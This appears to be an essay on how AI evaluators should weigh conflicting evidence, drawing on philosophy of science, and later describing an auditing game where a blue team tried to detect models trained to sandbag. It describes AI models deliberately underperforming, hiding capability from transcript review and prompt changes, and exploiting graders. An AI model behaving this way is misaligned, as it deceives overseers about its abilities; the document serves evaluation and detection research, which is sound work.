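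Hudson's advice also assumes that scientists can tell which of their methods is reliable. The sociologist Harry Collins argues that experiments alone may not settle this during a dispute. His main example is the search for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to detect about seven peaks a day with a large aluminium bar that the waves were supposed to set vibrating. Six other experiments found nothing. Feiten writes in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, a summary of Collins's account, that Weber criticised all six and that Weber's critics found fault with five of them.

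Collins calls the problem the experimenter's regress. Physicists needed a good detector to find out whether detectable gravitational waves were reaching the Earth. But building one takes skill that nobody can fully write down, so the only sure sign of a good detector is that it produces the right result, and the physicists disagreed about what the right result was. Collins (2018), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, says that other people's negative results were not enough to defeat Weber's claims. Certain scientists also had to make a determined effort to get everyone to agree on which experiments were competent.

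AI evaluators can get into the same circle. When a model fails a long task, they need to know whether their prompts and harness brought out its best performance, and the clearest evidence of that would be a success. People who believe the model is capable can always blame the prompts and harness, while those who don't can blame the model.

The usual solution is calibration, which means testing an instrument on something known. Some of Weber's critics sent electrical pulses into their detectors and eventually persuaded him to do the same. Their detectors turned out to be at least as sensitive as his. Collins replies that this proves something only if a pulse affects the detector's bar as a gravitational wave would. One physicist raised this objection, because a pulse acts on one end of the bar and a wave acts on all of it. In *Paper 3*, a note on this research, Collins suggests that Weber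 could have resisted his critics for longer by rejecting the calibration.

The physicists' later practice shows that calibration is useful but limited. Collins describes how teams working on newer detectors secretly added fake signals to their data to give the analysts practice in finding one. Even then, he says, the analysis depended on assumptions that nobody could prove. AI evaluators do something similar when they test their methods on model organisms, which are models trained to have a known trait.

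Collins's critics think he overstates the importance of such assumptions. Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, reports Allan Franklin's reply that calibration is a reasonable way to validate results independently of how physicists interpret them. Collins responds that he never claimed Weber's critics were irrational or that replication was impossible. His remaining argument is that calibration depends on judging whether the known case is similar enough to the unknown one.

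In *Objectivity in Experimental Inquiry*, Culp responds to Collins by arguing that scientists should use several techniques. If techniques that depend on different theories produce the same data, this supports both the data and the techniques, so scientists don't have to assume in advance that any of them works. Her example is DNA sequencing, where techniques based on different chemistry often agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes Stegenga's objection that different techniques often conflict, in which case scientists can't use Culp's solution.

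Culp's example works especially well because a DNA sequence contains so much detail. There are about a trillion possible sequences of twenty letters, so two faulty techniques would almost never produce the same one by chance. But two capability tests that each answer yes or no at random will agree half the time. Evaluators can make chance agreement less likely by comparing detailed results, such as which of fifty tasks each method predicts the model can do, instead of a single verdict.

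Researchers can also establish that one technique is reliable without comparing its results with another's. Gandenberger, in *Producing a Robust Body of Data with a Single Technique*, describes how Joseph Erlanger, Herbert Gasser and George Bishop introduced the cathode-ray oscillograph in the 1920s to record electrical signals in nerves. They applied known steady voltages and found that the spot on the screen moved in proportion to the voltage. But the voltage in a nerve changes quickly, so they also needed to know that the device could respond fast enough.

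Several other observations suggested that it could. Alternating current of a known frequency produced the expected curve. The shock that they used to stimulate the nerve leaked into the recording as a separate spike, as it should have, whereas on the older string galvanometer the shock and the nerve's signal ran together. When they squeezed the nerve, parts of the signal disappeared in an order that seemed to match the order in which nerves lose their functions.

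These checks relied on largely different assumptions, so an error in one would not have undermined the rest. Gandenberger's case supports Hudson's view by showing that scientists can establish reliability without a rival technique. But it also relies on the principle that varied evidence is stronger, applied to the instrument rather than the conclusion.

### Can weak methods outvote a good one?

Methodological purists, who think researchers should choose one method and stick to it, also object that people who try to run several methods at once will be overstretched and make more mistakes. Heesen and colleagues reply that separate teams can run the methods and someone else can compare the results. This is realistic for AI, where developers, government institutes and outside groups often evaluate the same model.

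Money spent on a second method can't be spent on improving the first. Doubling a test from 100 questions to 200 reduces the standard error of a 50% score from 5 percentage points to about 3.5. This may be better value than a second method if the main worry is random error, but it won't help if the answers have leaked.

Adding a poor method can also make the result less accurate if it counts as much as a good one. Suppose that one method answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, two others do so 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Following the majority gives the right answer 87% of the time, which is worse than using the best method alone. The two weaker methods would each have to be right more than 75% of the time for the vote to help.

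An evaluator who knows these figures can avoid the problem by weighting the results. If yes and no were equally likely at first and both weaker methods contradict the best one, the best method is still probably right, but the probability is only 62%. If both agree with it, the probability is 98%. The weaker methods never change the verdict in this example, but they greatly affect how much the evaluator should trust it.

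Heesen and colleagues consider what to do when nobody knows how good the methods are. They start from W. E. B. Du Bois's *The Philadelphia Negro* (1899), for which he surveyed the predominantly Black households of the city's Seventh Ward. He had four ways to estimate a household's income: the family's own figure, average pay in its members' occupations, the work time they said they had lost, and the apparent circumstances of the home. He doubted all four, so he based each estimate on at least three. Heesen and colleagues interpret this as a vote among methods, with extra weight for the family's own figure.

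In their simplified version, each method gives one answer, which counts as one vote. A "triangulator" accepts the answer with the most votes and breaks ties at random, although a real evaluator could also withhold judgement. A purist chooses one method and accepts its answer.

Suppose there are four possible answers and three independent methods. Each method has a 1/3 chance of giving the right answer and a 2/9 chance of giving each of the wrong ones. The purist is right 1/3 of the time, or 27/81. The triangulator's chances are as follows:

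- all three methods are right: (1/3)³ = 3/81
- exactly two are right: 3 × (1/3)² × (2/3) = 18/81
- one is right, the other two give different wrong answers, and the triangulator happens to pick the right one: 3 × (1/3) × (2/3)² × (2/3) × (1/3) = 8/81

The total is 29/81, or 36%, against the purist's 33%, which is a small gain for two extra methods. But the triangulator can also judge from the votes how likely the answer is to be right: 41% when at least two methods agree, and only 27% when all three differ and the triangulator picks one at random. Heesen and colleagues prove that the triangulator does better than the purist with three or more methods, as long as the methods are independent and equally good, and each is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one.

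A purist would object to the assumption that every method is of some use. Heesen and colleagues therefore consider the case they think favours purists most, in which one method is always right and the others give random answers. With three possible answers and two random methods, there is a 5/9 chance that at least one random method gives the right answer, which then has a majority. There is a 2/9 chance that the random methods give different wrong answers, which leaves a three-way tie and a one-in-three chance of picking the right answer. In the remaining 2/9 of cases, both give the same wrong answer, which then has the majority.

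The triangulator is therefore right 5/9 + 2/27 = 17/27 of the time, or 63%. Someone who chooses a method at random is right 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/3) = 15/27 of the time, or 56%. Someone who knows which method is perfect can use it and always be right, so voting makes sense here only because the triangulator doesn't know which one it is.

Heesen and colleagues leave open how much correlation between errors would undo this advantage, but it can be worked out for this example. Suppose the two guessing methods share a fault that sometimes makes them return the same guess. Their shared guess then wins the vote, so the triangulator is right only 1/3 of the time. If this happens in a quarter of cases, the triangulator's overall success rate falls to 15/27, the same as choosing a method at random. Heesen and colleagues recommend counting two methods as one if they almost always agree. Counting the guessing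 methods as one would help here, but a fault that appears in a quarter of cases is much harder to notice than near-constant agreement.

They also accept that a strategy may be good for one researcher but bad for a field if everyone adopts it. If every evaluator only compared existing results, nobody would improve the methods.

### How confident must an evaluator be to back one method?

Evaluators usually have at least some idea which method is best. The comparison with a random choice doesn't cover this, but a little arithmetic beyond Heesen and colleagues' paper gives the break-even point. Let c be the probability that the evaluator's favourite method is the perfect one. If it isn't, it still has a 1/3 chance of guessing the right answer. Backing the favourite and holding an equal vote are therefore equally good when

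c + (1 − c)/3 = 17/27

which gives c = 4/9, or 44%. An evaluator with no idea which of the three methods is perfect would start at 33%, so it doesn't take much extra confidence to justify ignoring the vote.

The table shows how the break-even point changes with the number of possible answers. The success rates for four answers are from Heesen and colleagues, and the other figures follow from the same model. The last two rows show that the break-even point doesn't depend on how good the best method is, as long as the other two perform at chance.

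| Three methods, two of which guess | Equal vote | Method chosen at random | Best method, if known | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers, best method always right | 75% | 67% | 100% | 1/2 |
| Three answers, best method always right | 63% | 56% | 100% | 4/9 |
| Four answers, best method always right | 56% | 50% | 100% | 5/12 |
| Four answers, best method right 1/3 of the time | 28.5% | 27.8% | 33.3% | 5/12 |

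Evaluators can improve on an equal vote by giving their favourite method more weight, as Du Bois did. In the three-answer example, the best rule is to follow the favourite unless the other two methods agree on a different answer. As long as c is below 1/2, this rule does better than always following the favourite.

The break-even point is also higher if the other methods do better than guessing. If each is right half the time, it rises from 44% to 58%. Most methods for evaluating AI models are probably better than guessing, so the break-even point in practice is above 44%, unless the weaker methods share a fault, which would lower it again.

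The same example gives some support to Hudson's recommendation to check the best method. Suppose an evaluator picks one of the three methods at random and tries it on a single case with a known answer. If the method gets the answer right, the probability that it is the perfect one rises from 33% to 60%, and the evaluator keeps using it. If it gets the answer wrong, the evaluator switches to one of the other two. This strategy gives the right answer to the next question 19/27 of the time, compared with 17/27 for an equal vote among all three methods.

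But this calculation makes checking look easier than it is. One mistake is enough to show that a method isn't perfect, but all real methods make mistakes, so an evaluator has to compare how often they make them. An evaluator would need to test each method on about 60 known cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 70% of the time. If the question is whether a model has some capability, that means finding about 60 models already known to have or lack it.

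Evaluators can most easily justify strong confidence in one method when it shows a success others can check. If a model repeatedly and genuinely breaks into a practice network, a poor score on a written security quiz is little reason to doubt that it can. The same applies to a computer proof when trusted software has checked every step. Hudson's advice works well in these cases because evaluators can inspect the success itself and don't need a long record of the method's past accuracy.

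A failure is harder to interpret, but checks like those on the oscillograph can help. Evaluators can confirm that human experts can finish the tasks, plant a known shortcut to see whether their monitoring catches it, and remove a necessary tool to see whether the score drops. These checks can show that the tasks and scoring work, but not that the evaluators' prompts would bring out the full ability of a new model, particularly one that is better than earlier models at recognising tests. There may also be no model yet known to have a particular dangerous skill, so evaluators may have no natural example for measuring how often their method would miss it.

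## What can explain a disagreement between two methods?

Before deciding which of two seemingly conflicting results to believe, evaluators need to know whether the methods measured the same thing and, if so, what could have made the results differ.

### Inconsistent and incongruent results

Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, distinguishes inconsistent results from incongruent ones. Results are inconsistent when one supports a claim and another supports its denial, as when one team finds that a model can break into a certain practice network and another finds that it can't. Results are incongruent when they bear on different claims, so comparing them requires further assumptions. For example, one team might report that the model scored 85% on a security quiz, and another that it needed four hours to break into the network. To tell whether these results conflict,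 we would have to assume how quiz scores relate to hours of work.

Stegenga's example is influenza. When he wrote, experts disagreed about whether it could spread through the air or only through close contact. Clinicians pointed out that outbreaks didn't scatter over long distances, and that hospital staff rarely caught the disease unless they cared for patients closely. Some virologists cited mathematical models of sneezes and a case in which one passenger infected many others on a grounded aeroplane. Health authorities had to choose between cheap surgical masks and expensive filtering ones. The British health department appealed to the "balance of evidence" without explaining how it had weighed clinical experience against a mathematical model.

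Part of this conflict may have been incongruity. The clinicians knew how influenza usually spreads, while the aeroplane case was evidence about whether it can spread through the air at all, so both could have been right. AI evaluators can seem to disagree in the same way if one means that a model usually fails at a task and another means that it sometimes succeeds.

Philosophers call a claim robust when several methods with independent assumptions support it. Stegenga accepts that robustness is valuable when all the evidence agrees, but he thinks such agreement is rare. When methods conflict, he says, robustness is "worse than useless", because using several methods created the problem. The usual advice is to gather another kind of evidence, which may only add to the conflict.

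In *Robust and Discordant Evidence*, Hey (2015) draws on clinical research to argue in reply that robustness matters as an aim of inquiry, which can guide research before anyone achieves it. Researchers who expect two methods to agree will treat a conflict as a sign that they have misunderstood something and try to find out why the methods differ. An evaluator who runs only one test, for example, might never discover that its grader is faulty.

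Stegenga's point still holds despite this reply, because people searching for agreement don't know what to believe until they find it. The search can also go wrong. Stegenga mentions William Bechtel's observation that scientists often calibrate new techniques to existing ones, which makes any later agreement between them less independent. If evaluators adjusted a long practical task until its scores matched a benchmark's, the match would no longer be evidence for either test.

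### Opposite results need not cancel

Stegenga also sees no obvious way to combine conflicting results that differ in strength. His example comes from particle physics, where some experiments look for a single striking picture of a rare event and others count large numbers of less striking ones. An AI evaluator might similarly have one transcript of a successful break-in and a low average score on hundreds of written questions.

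Likelihood ratios offer a way to combine such results, provided the evaluator can estimate them. Suppose that a capable model has a 60% chance of breaking into a practice network, while an incapable one has a 3% chance of appearing to do so because of some fault in the test. A success then has a likelihood ratio of 20. Suppose also that capable models fail a written quiz 20% of the time and incapable ones fail it 80% of the time, so that a failure has a ratio of 0.25. If a model breaks into the network but fails the quiz, and the two methods are conditionally independent, the net ratio is

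20 × 0.25 = 5

An evaluator who started at 50% should now put the probability that the model has the capability at 83%. Counting one result for and one against would have left it at 50%, but the two results would cancel only if the success had a likelihood ratio of 4.

This answers only part of Stegenga's objection, because the evaluator may not know the ratios. If a loophole gave incapable models an 8% chance of a false success instead of 3%, the ratio for the success would be 7.5, the net ratio would fall to about 1.9, and the probability would fall to 65%. The evaluator needs to know how likely such a loophole is to judge how much evidence a surprising success provides.

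### The possible causes

Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros (2024), in *Persistent Evidential Discordance*, sort the causes of conflict into one-off errors (such as a mistyped number), noise and bias. Conflicts from errors or noise usually fade as research continues. Bias produces lasting conflicts, and collecting more data in the same way won't resolve them.

One way to explain a disagreement between two methods is to trace each result from the raw data to the conclusion, using records of how researchers produced and processed the data. The processing alone can change a result. A 2022 study by Nate Breznau and colleagues suggests that independent teams often reach conflicting findings even when they analyse the same data. For an AI evaluation, the records should show the model version, the instructions, the tools, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. Comparing these records takes little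 work and may reveal the cause before anyone runs another test.

If the records don't explain the gap, chance is usually the easiest explanation to check. If two teams each draw 100 questions from the same large pool and the model's true success rate is 50%, their scores will differ by ten points or more about 18% of the time. With 400 questions each, this happens about 0.5% of the time. A gap due to chance should shrink as the teams add questions or runs, and it may reverse.

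If the gap persists when both tests are repeated, the tests may be measuring different constructs, in which case both results can be correct. For example, a model may pass a quiz on software repair but fail to repair a large program. If the constructs differ, many other models will probably show the same gap, and failures on the large program will cluster in the parts of the task that the quiz left out. The evaluator can check by removing one difference between the tests at a time. If the model repairs the program once someone tells it which file contains the fault, its weakness is in searching the program rather than repairing it.

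If under-elicitation explains the disagreement, the transcripts of the low-scoring test will often contain misread instructions, badly formatted answers or refusals, and the score may jump when someone changes the prompt or tools. A good check is to ask people who believe the model is capable to improve the set-up, then score the model with their set-up on tasks they haven't seen. If the score rises a lot, the original set-up was holding the model back. If it doesn't, under-elicitation is less likely, although these people may also have missed the right prompt.

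When the high score is the suspect one, the test's answers may have leaked into the model's training data. The model may then know details of the test that it couldn't have worked out. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which Deng and colleagues hid one answer option in questions from benchmarks such as MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. Models guessed the missing option more than half the time.

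The standard test for leaks is to write new questions, but these may be harder than the old ones. An older model, trained before anyone published the old questions, can serve as a control. Suppose the new model falls from 80% on the old questions to 60% on the new ones, and the older model falls from 50% to 45%. Extra difficulty probably explains about five points of the new model's 20-point drop, and leaks probably explain much of the rest.

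A model can also get a falsely high score by exploiting a flaw in the grader. These false passes will cluster on tasks that share the same weak check, and the work will look wrong to a person who examines it. Evaluators can have someone grade a sample of the passes by hand, then fix the flaw and rerun the tasks to see whether the model still passes without it.

When fine-tuning produced the higher score, evaluators can check how the score rose with the number of training examples. A sharp rise that then levels off suggests that the model already had the skill, while a slow, steady rise suggests that the training taught it. Evaluators can also train a second copy of the model on examples in the same format but from an unrelated subject. If that copy improves as much, the training probably didn't need to teach the subject.

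A model that is sandbagging might fail easy questions while solving harder ones that require the same knowledge, or do worse when the instructions make clear that a high score would have consequences. It might even score below chance. Random guessing on 100 four-option questions produces ten or fewer correct answers less than once in a thousand attempts, so a model with such a score may be able to answer correctly and be avoiding the right answers. But an answer key that doesn't match the questions could have the same effect, so the evaluator should check the key first. Disguising the test or briefly fine-tuning the model on correct answers may then recover the hidden skill, though tests of these techniques have had mixed results.

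Finally, the model may perform equally well in both studies but be compared against different baselines. For example, 40% of the people with AI help might complete a task in each of two uplift trials. If 20% of the comparison group succeed in one trial and 38% in the other, perhaps because some of them secretly used an AI system too, the AI seems to add 20 percentage points in the first trial and only 2 in the second. The evaluator can spot this by comparing the raw success rates before looking at the differences, and can test whether secret AI use explains it by running the comparison group again under closer supervision.

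Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros describe a dispute in psychology that may have involved a fault of this kind. In 1996 John Bargh and colleagues reported that people who had built sentences from words associated with old age, such as "bingo" and "Florida", walked away more slowly than a comparison group. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues failed to repeat the finding in 2012 and suggested that the effect appeared only when the experimenters knew which group each person was in. Bargh replied that small differences between the experiments might explain the results. A trial that varied only what the experimenters knew would have tested Doyen's explanation directly, but more trials of either original design wouldn't have settled the dispute.

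### Separating the skill from the method

Many of these explanations depend on whether a score reflects the model's skill or the way someone tested it. Psychologists have a standard technique for separating the two. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, point out that every test combines a trait with a method and that both affect the score.

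In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty had a correlation of 0.74, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. But the courtesy ratings had a correlation of only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings reflected how children rate each other more than they reflected courtesy.

Campbell and Fiske's solution is to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and calculate the correlation between every pair of tests, in a table they call a multitrait-multimethod matrix. An evaluator might apply this to AI by testing many models on security and chemistry, with a quiz and a long practical task for each subject. The four tests form six pairs, which fall into the three kinds below. The correlations are invented, and for simplicity both pairs of a kind have the same value.

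| Pairs of tests | If scores mostly follow the skill | If scores mostly follow the method | If the tests don't separate the skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same skill, different methods (security quiz and security task; chemistry quiz and chemistry task) | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Different skills, same method (both quizzes; both tasks) | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Different skills, different methods (security quiz and chemistry task; chemistry quiz and security task) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

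Two tests of the same skill should correlate well above zero, which psychologists call convergent validity. They should also correlate more strongly than tests that share neither skill nor method, and more strongly than tests that share only a method. These comparisons concern discriminant validity, which means that tests of different things give different results. Campbell and Fiske add that the skills should be related to each other in the same pattern whichever method researchers use, but checking this takes at least three skills.

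If scores depend mostly on the method of testing, a model's score on a security quiz will predict its score on a chemistry quiz better than it predicts the model's performance on a security task. It would then be no surprise if a model did well on the security quiz and badly on the security task. Campbell and Fiske thought such a strong effect of method was probably typical of tests of individual differences in people.

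If the tests don't separate the skills, the quiz and the task agree about security, but no more than they agree about other skills. Campbell and Fiske's classic example is a test of social intelligence that Robert Thorndike examined in 1936. Its parts correlated less with each other than with tests of general mental alertness, so there was little reason to think it measured a separate ability.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) applies this reasoning to 53 language models and 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. It groups benchmarks meant to measure similar concepts and compares how they rank the models. Rankings from benchmarks for the same safety concept were often weakly correlated, perhaps because the designers understood the concept differently. Capability benchmarks for different concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, often correlated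 as closely as those for the same concept. In some cases, benchmarks with similar designs agreed more than benchmarks for the same concept.

BBQ-accuracy, a widely reported score, is supposed to measure bias, but Desai and colleagues found that its rankings were closer to those of reasoning benchmarks than to those of other bias benchmarks. If BBQ-accuracy disagrees with another measure of bias, it is probably because the two measure different constructs.

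Their results suggest that evaluators should be careful when interpreting agreement between capability benchmarks, because high scores on two reasoning tests may mostly reflect general ability. But they don't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and larger models tend to be better at most tasks, so two distinct skills could rise together. Sakhawat and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kearns, which found that simple statistical models of benchmark scores tend to pick up model size instead of specific capabilities. Desai and colleagues also had to work with existing benchmarks, whose designers hadn't tested every concept by every method.

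Researchers have also used the matrix to study models' apparent personalities. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares a new questionnaire for language models with an established personality questionnaire. Both rely on models' self-reports, so they could agree for that reason alone. A more demanding check compared the questionnaire scores with people's ratings of 2,500 responses to other prompts and found a gap between the models' self-reports and their behavior.

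Sakhawat and colleagues propose a broader version that divides an observed change in a model's answers into the effect of a trait, the effect of the method and random error. If a model's answers change when evaluators translate a question but not when they reword it, the translation probably caused the change. Sakhawat and colleagues exclude arithmetic, formal logic and program code because changing one character can reverse the meaning of an answer, so their version doesn't cover many tests of technical capabilities.

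Even a complete matrix can't reveal a fault that affects every model equally, because correlations depend on how models compare with one another. If a poor harness cut every model's score on long tasks in half, none of the correlations would change. The matrix also needs results from many models. With thirty unrelated models, an observed correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.66, and models from the same developer are not fully independent.

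What counts as part of the method also depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. A model that ignores formatting instructions may get an unfairly low score on a chemistry quiz, but a test of instruction-following should measure that weakness. Campbell and Fiske make the same point about people's tendency to agree with questionnaire statements regardless of their content.

### Choosing the next test

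The matrix can show that a test is sensitive to its format, but an evaluator with one puzzling model still has to find out what happened in that case. Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* gives a useful rule for choosing a new test. The test has to separate the researcher's favoured explanation from a rival that the earlier results didn't rule out, but it doesn't have to be very different from the earlier tests. Ideally, the favoured explanation makes one result very likely and the rival makes the opposite result very likely.

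When Robert Brown studied Brownian motion, he replaced the pollen with mineral powders and kept most of the experiment the same. The powders moved too, which ruled out a vital force in living matter as the cause.

Schupbach proves that when a test of this kind favours an explanation, the explanation becomes more probable. The increase depends on how plausible the rival was. Suppose the favoured explanation has a probability of 50%, and a new result eliminates one rival without counting against any of the others. The favoured explanation rises to 71% if the eliminated rival had a probability of 30%, but only to 51% if it had a probability of 2%. Evaluators should therefore usually aim the next test at the most plausible rival rather than the easiest one to test.

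Schupbach was explaining why scientists repeat a result in different ways, but his rule also works for a gap between two results. In the table's example, a model does well on a quiz and badly on a long task in the same subject. For each explanation, the table shows the predicted effect on the gap if the evaluators make one change.

| Explanation | Repeat both tests with more runs and questions | Write new quiz questions | Improve the prompts and harness for the task | Fine-tune briefly on similar tasks |
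|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Narrows | Probably narrows | Probably narrows | Probably narrows |
| Different constructs | Stays | Stays | Mostly stays | Stays, unless training teaches the task |
| Under-elicitation on the task | Stays | Stays | Narrows | Narrows |
| Leaked quiz answers | Stays | Narrows | Mostly stays | Stays, unless training teaches the task |
| Sandbagging on the task | Stays | Stays | May stay | Often narrows |

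If the gap between two methods is due to chance, it will probably narrow when evaluators rerun either test, whatever else they change. They should therefore repeat the original tests first, or they may attribute an improvement to a new prompt when it would have happened anyway. Fine-tuning can remove both under-elicitation and sandbagging, so it is a poor way to tell which one caused the gap.

Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts that Schupbach's account fits some experiments but doubts that it fits many uses of scientific models. If several computer models predict that a policy will eradicate a disease, the fact that it would do so can explain their agreement only if the models represent the disease well enough. Practice networks raise a similar problem if they all lack a real company's defences, as in the earlier example of two hacking tests.

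Suppose a model scores 30% on a set of tasks when evaluators prompt it and 60% after they fine-tune it. The evaluators think there is a 50% chance that the model already had the ability, a 30% chance that the training taught it, and a 20% chance that test answers leaked into the training examples. They decide to write new test items and see whether the gain persists.

The evaluators put the probability that the gain would persist at 0.8 if the ability was already there, 0.3 if the training taught it, and 0.05 if answers leaked. They expect an existing ability to carry over to fresh items, a newly taught one to be narrower, and memorised answers to be almost no help. Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives 0.40, 0.09 and 0.01, which total 0.50. Dividing each product by this total gives the new probabilities of the three explanations. If the gain disappears, the corresponding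 products are 0.10, 0.21 and 0.19, which also total 0.50.

| Explanation | Prior | Chance that the gain persists | Probability if it persists | Probability if it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ability was already there | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Training taught it | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Answers leaked | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.38 |

If the gain persists, clearly the most likely explanation is that the model already had the ability. If the gain disappears, the model probably didn't already have it, but the result barely helps distinguish whether training taught the ability or leaked the test answers. The evaluators would therefore search the training examples for test questions next.

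The result depends on what "fresh" means. If the new items closely resemble the training examples, a newly taught skill might persist as often as an existing one, with a probability of 0.8. If the skill did persist, there would then be a 62% chance that the model already had it and a 37% chance that the training taught it. The test would still detect leaks well, but it would no longer help the evaluators tell an existing skill from a newly taught one, which was their main question.

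Giving the same training to a weaker model known to lack the ability could show whether the training taught the first model the ability or drew out one it already had. Suppose the weaker model would improve as much as the first with probability 0.1 if the first model already had the ability, 0.8 if the training taught it, and 0.7 if the training leaked answers. Suppose also that, after the first model's gain persisted on fresh items, the probability is 80% that it already had the ability and 18% that the training taught it. A similar improvement in the weaker model would change these probabilities to 34% and 61%. If the weaker model didn't improve as much, the probability that the first model already had the ability would rise to 94%.

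On these figures, the evaluators would have done better to train the weaker model first. If they ran only that test and chose the most probable explanation, they would be right 69% of the time, compared with 61% if they used only the fresh items. Other estimates could change the order, but the calculation takes a few minutes, and writing a new set of test items may take weeks.

More than one explanation can be true at once, so the evaluators may learn more by measuring how much of the gain persists than by asking only whether it does. If the model scores 30% on the fresh items before training and 50% after, 20 points of the original 30-point gain have carried over. Leaked answers or narrow training could account for the other ten.

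## How should signs of hidden capability be weighed against a low score?

Sandbagging is one of the hardest explanations for a low score to test, because a model that deliberately underperforms on one test may do the same on the next. Evaluators usually have to rely on indirect signs, such as strange mistakes in a transcript, a probe result that seems to indicate deception, or a score that jumps after a little training. Each of these signs can also appear when a model is hiding nothing.

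In an ordinary evaluation, nobody knows whether the model is sandbagging, so nobody finds out which signs were right. Model organisms avoid this problem because their makers know what they trained into them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025) describes a contest using such models, in which one team prepared a mixture of benign and sandbagging models and another team tried to tell them apart. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), FAR.AI (a research organisation) and the developer Anthropic.

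### The auditing game

The red team of three or four people prepared five models and chose five sets of tasks: reasoning questions, coding problems, hard science questions, hacking challenges and tic-tac-toe. It had trained two of the models, Cedar and Oak, to underperform and could restore their performance, so it knew how far each one's scores had been lowered. A sandbagging model had to score at least ten percentage points below its restored level on at least one set of tasks. The other three models, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were benign, although the red team had given some of them odd habits to cause false alarms.

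A blue team of similar size received the models without knowing which were sandbagging. For each model, it had to estimate the probability of sandbagging, both overall and on particular tasks. It could compare each model with a smaller one that it knew to be benign, but not with the other models being tested, because a real evaluator may have only one model to judge.

In phase one, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. In phase two, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. Nobody told it the results between the phases. To win outright, it needed an overall credence of at least 90% for each sandbagging model and at most 50% for each benign one, along with evidence that a referee could follow.

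| Model | True status | Overall credence, phase one | Overall credence, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would have been right about 2.5 of them on average.

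The credences are less informative than the classifications. None of them lies between 50% and 90%. A credence in that range couldn't have helped the team win, and Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its credences for this reason. If we take them literally, the average squared difference between credence and truth was 0.63 in phase one and 0.45 in phase two. Lower is better, and answering 50% for every model would have scored 0.25.

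### Cedar and the probe that nobody trusted

The model Cedar scored 31% on the hacking challenges, but 58% when the red team restored its performance. It was also hiding 37 points at tic-tac-toe, 15 on the reasoning questions and smaller amounts on the other two sets. The blue team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts, either by hand or with automated tools. Changing the prompts improved Cedar's scores less than it improved Yew's and the trusted model's. The blue team concluded that Cedar was "the only model that should be deployed".

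The probe results suggested the opposite. The team had built the probes from activations recorded after telling each model to play an honest or a dishonest character. Cedar's deception scores were high across many tasks, in both the middle and the final layer, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. But the team wasn't sure what the probes were detecting, so it gave them little weight.

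Later analysis supports the probes. Cedar's deception scores were lower when the red team restored its performance, even after the researchers controlled for whether each answer was right, so the probes were not just detecting wrong answers. However, in tic-tac-toe the probes tended to indicate more deception when Cedar played well than when it blundered, which remains puzzling.

A majority vote among the three methods would have cleared Cedar. However, reading transcripts and changing prompts are both black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, so a model with convincing outputs can defeat both. This violates the earlier voting model's assumption that the methods are independent.

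Suppose that two black-box methods each flag 60% of sandbagging models and 20% of benign ones. A clean result from either method then has a likelihood ratio for sandbagging of 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. Suppose also that a probe flags 60% of sandbagging models and 15% of benign ones, so its alarm has a ratio of 4. Two models in five were sandbagging, so the prior is 40%. If all three methods are independent, the two clean results cancel the probe's alarm and the probability stays at 40%. If the two black-box methods always give the same result, they should count once, and the probability rises to 57%.

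Even that may give the clean results too much weight. In an earlier practice round with five simpler models, the blue team gave the two sandbagging models credences of 91% and 49%, and the benign ones 15% to 30%. The transcripts of the model rated 91% contained mistakes that looked deliberate, such as leaving off the last row of a table or rounding to the wrong number of decimal places. Cedar made no such obvious mistakes. If black-box methods raise suspicion about models like Cedar no more often than about benign models, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of one and is not evidence either way. In the example, the probe's alarm would then raise the probability to 73%.

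In phase two, the blue team took each set of tasks that didn't involve tools and trained Cedar repeatedly on one example of a stronger model solving a problem from it, then measured Cedar's score on the whole set. Scores rose sharply, and they rose most on the sets where Cedar had the most hidden capability. Training on a single science question also raised Cedar's score by 17 points on the hacking challenges and 41 points at tic-tac-toe. These results raised the team's credence that Cedar was hiding capability from 25% to 96%.

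### Baobab's false alarms

Baobab was benign, and it scored higher than the model the red team built it from on all four sets of tasks where the blue team had to judge it. The blue team couldn't know this, and gave it a credence of 92% in both phases.

Several methods had given reason to suspect that Baobab was sandbagging. An automated transcript reader reported "strong evidence of sandbagging" on the science questions, citing nonsensical arithmetic and accuracy suspiciously close to 50%. The probes also produced many alarms. Baobab scored only 28% at tic-tac-toe, while the smaller trusted model scored 97%. In phase two, training Baobab on one science question raised its science score by ten points.

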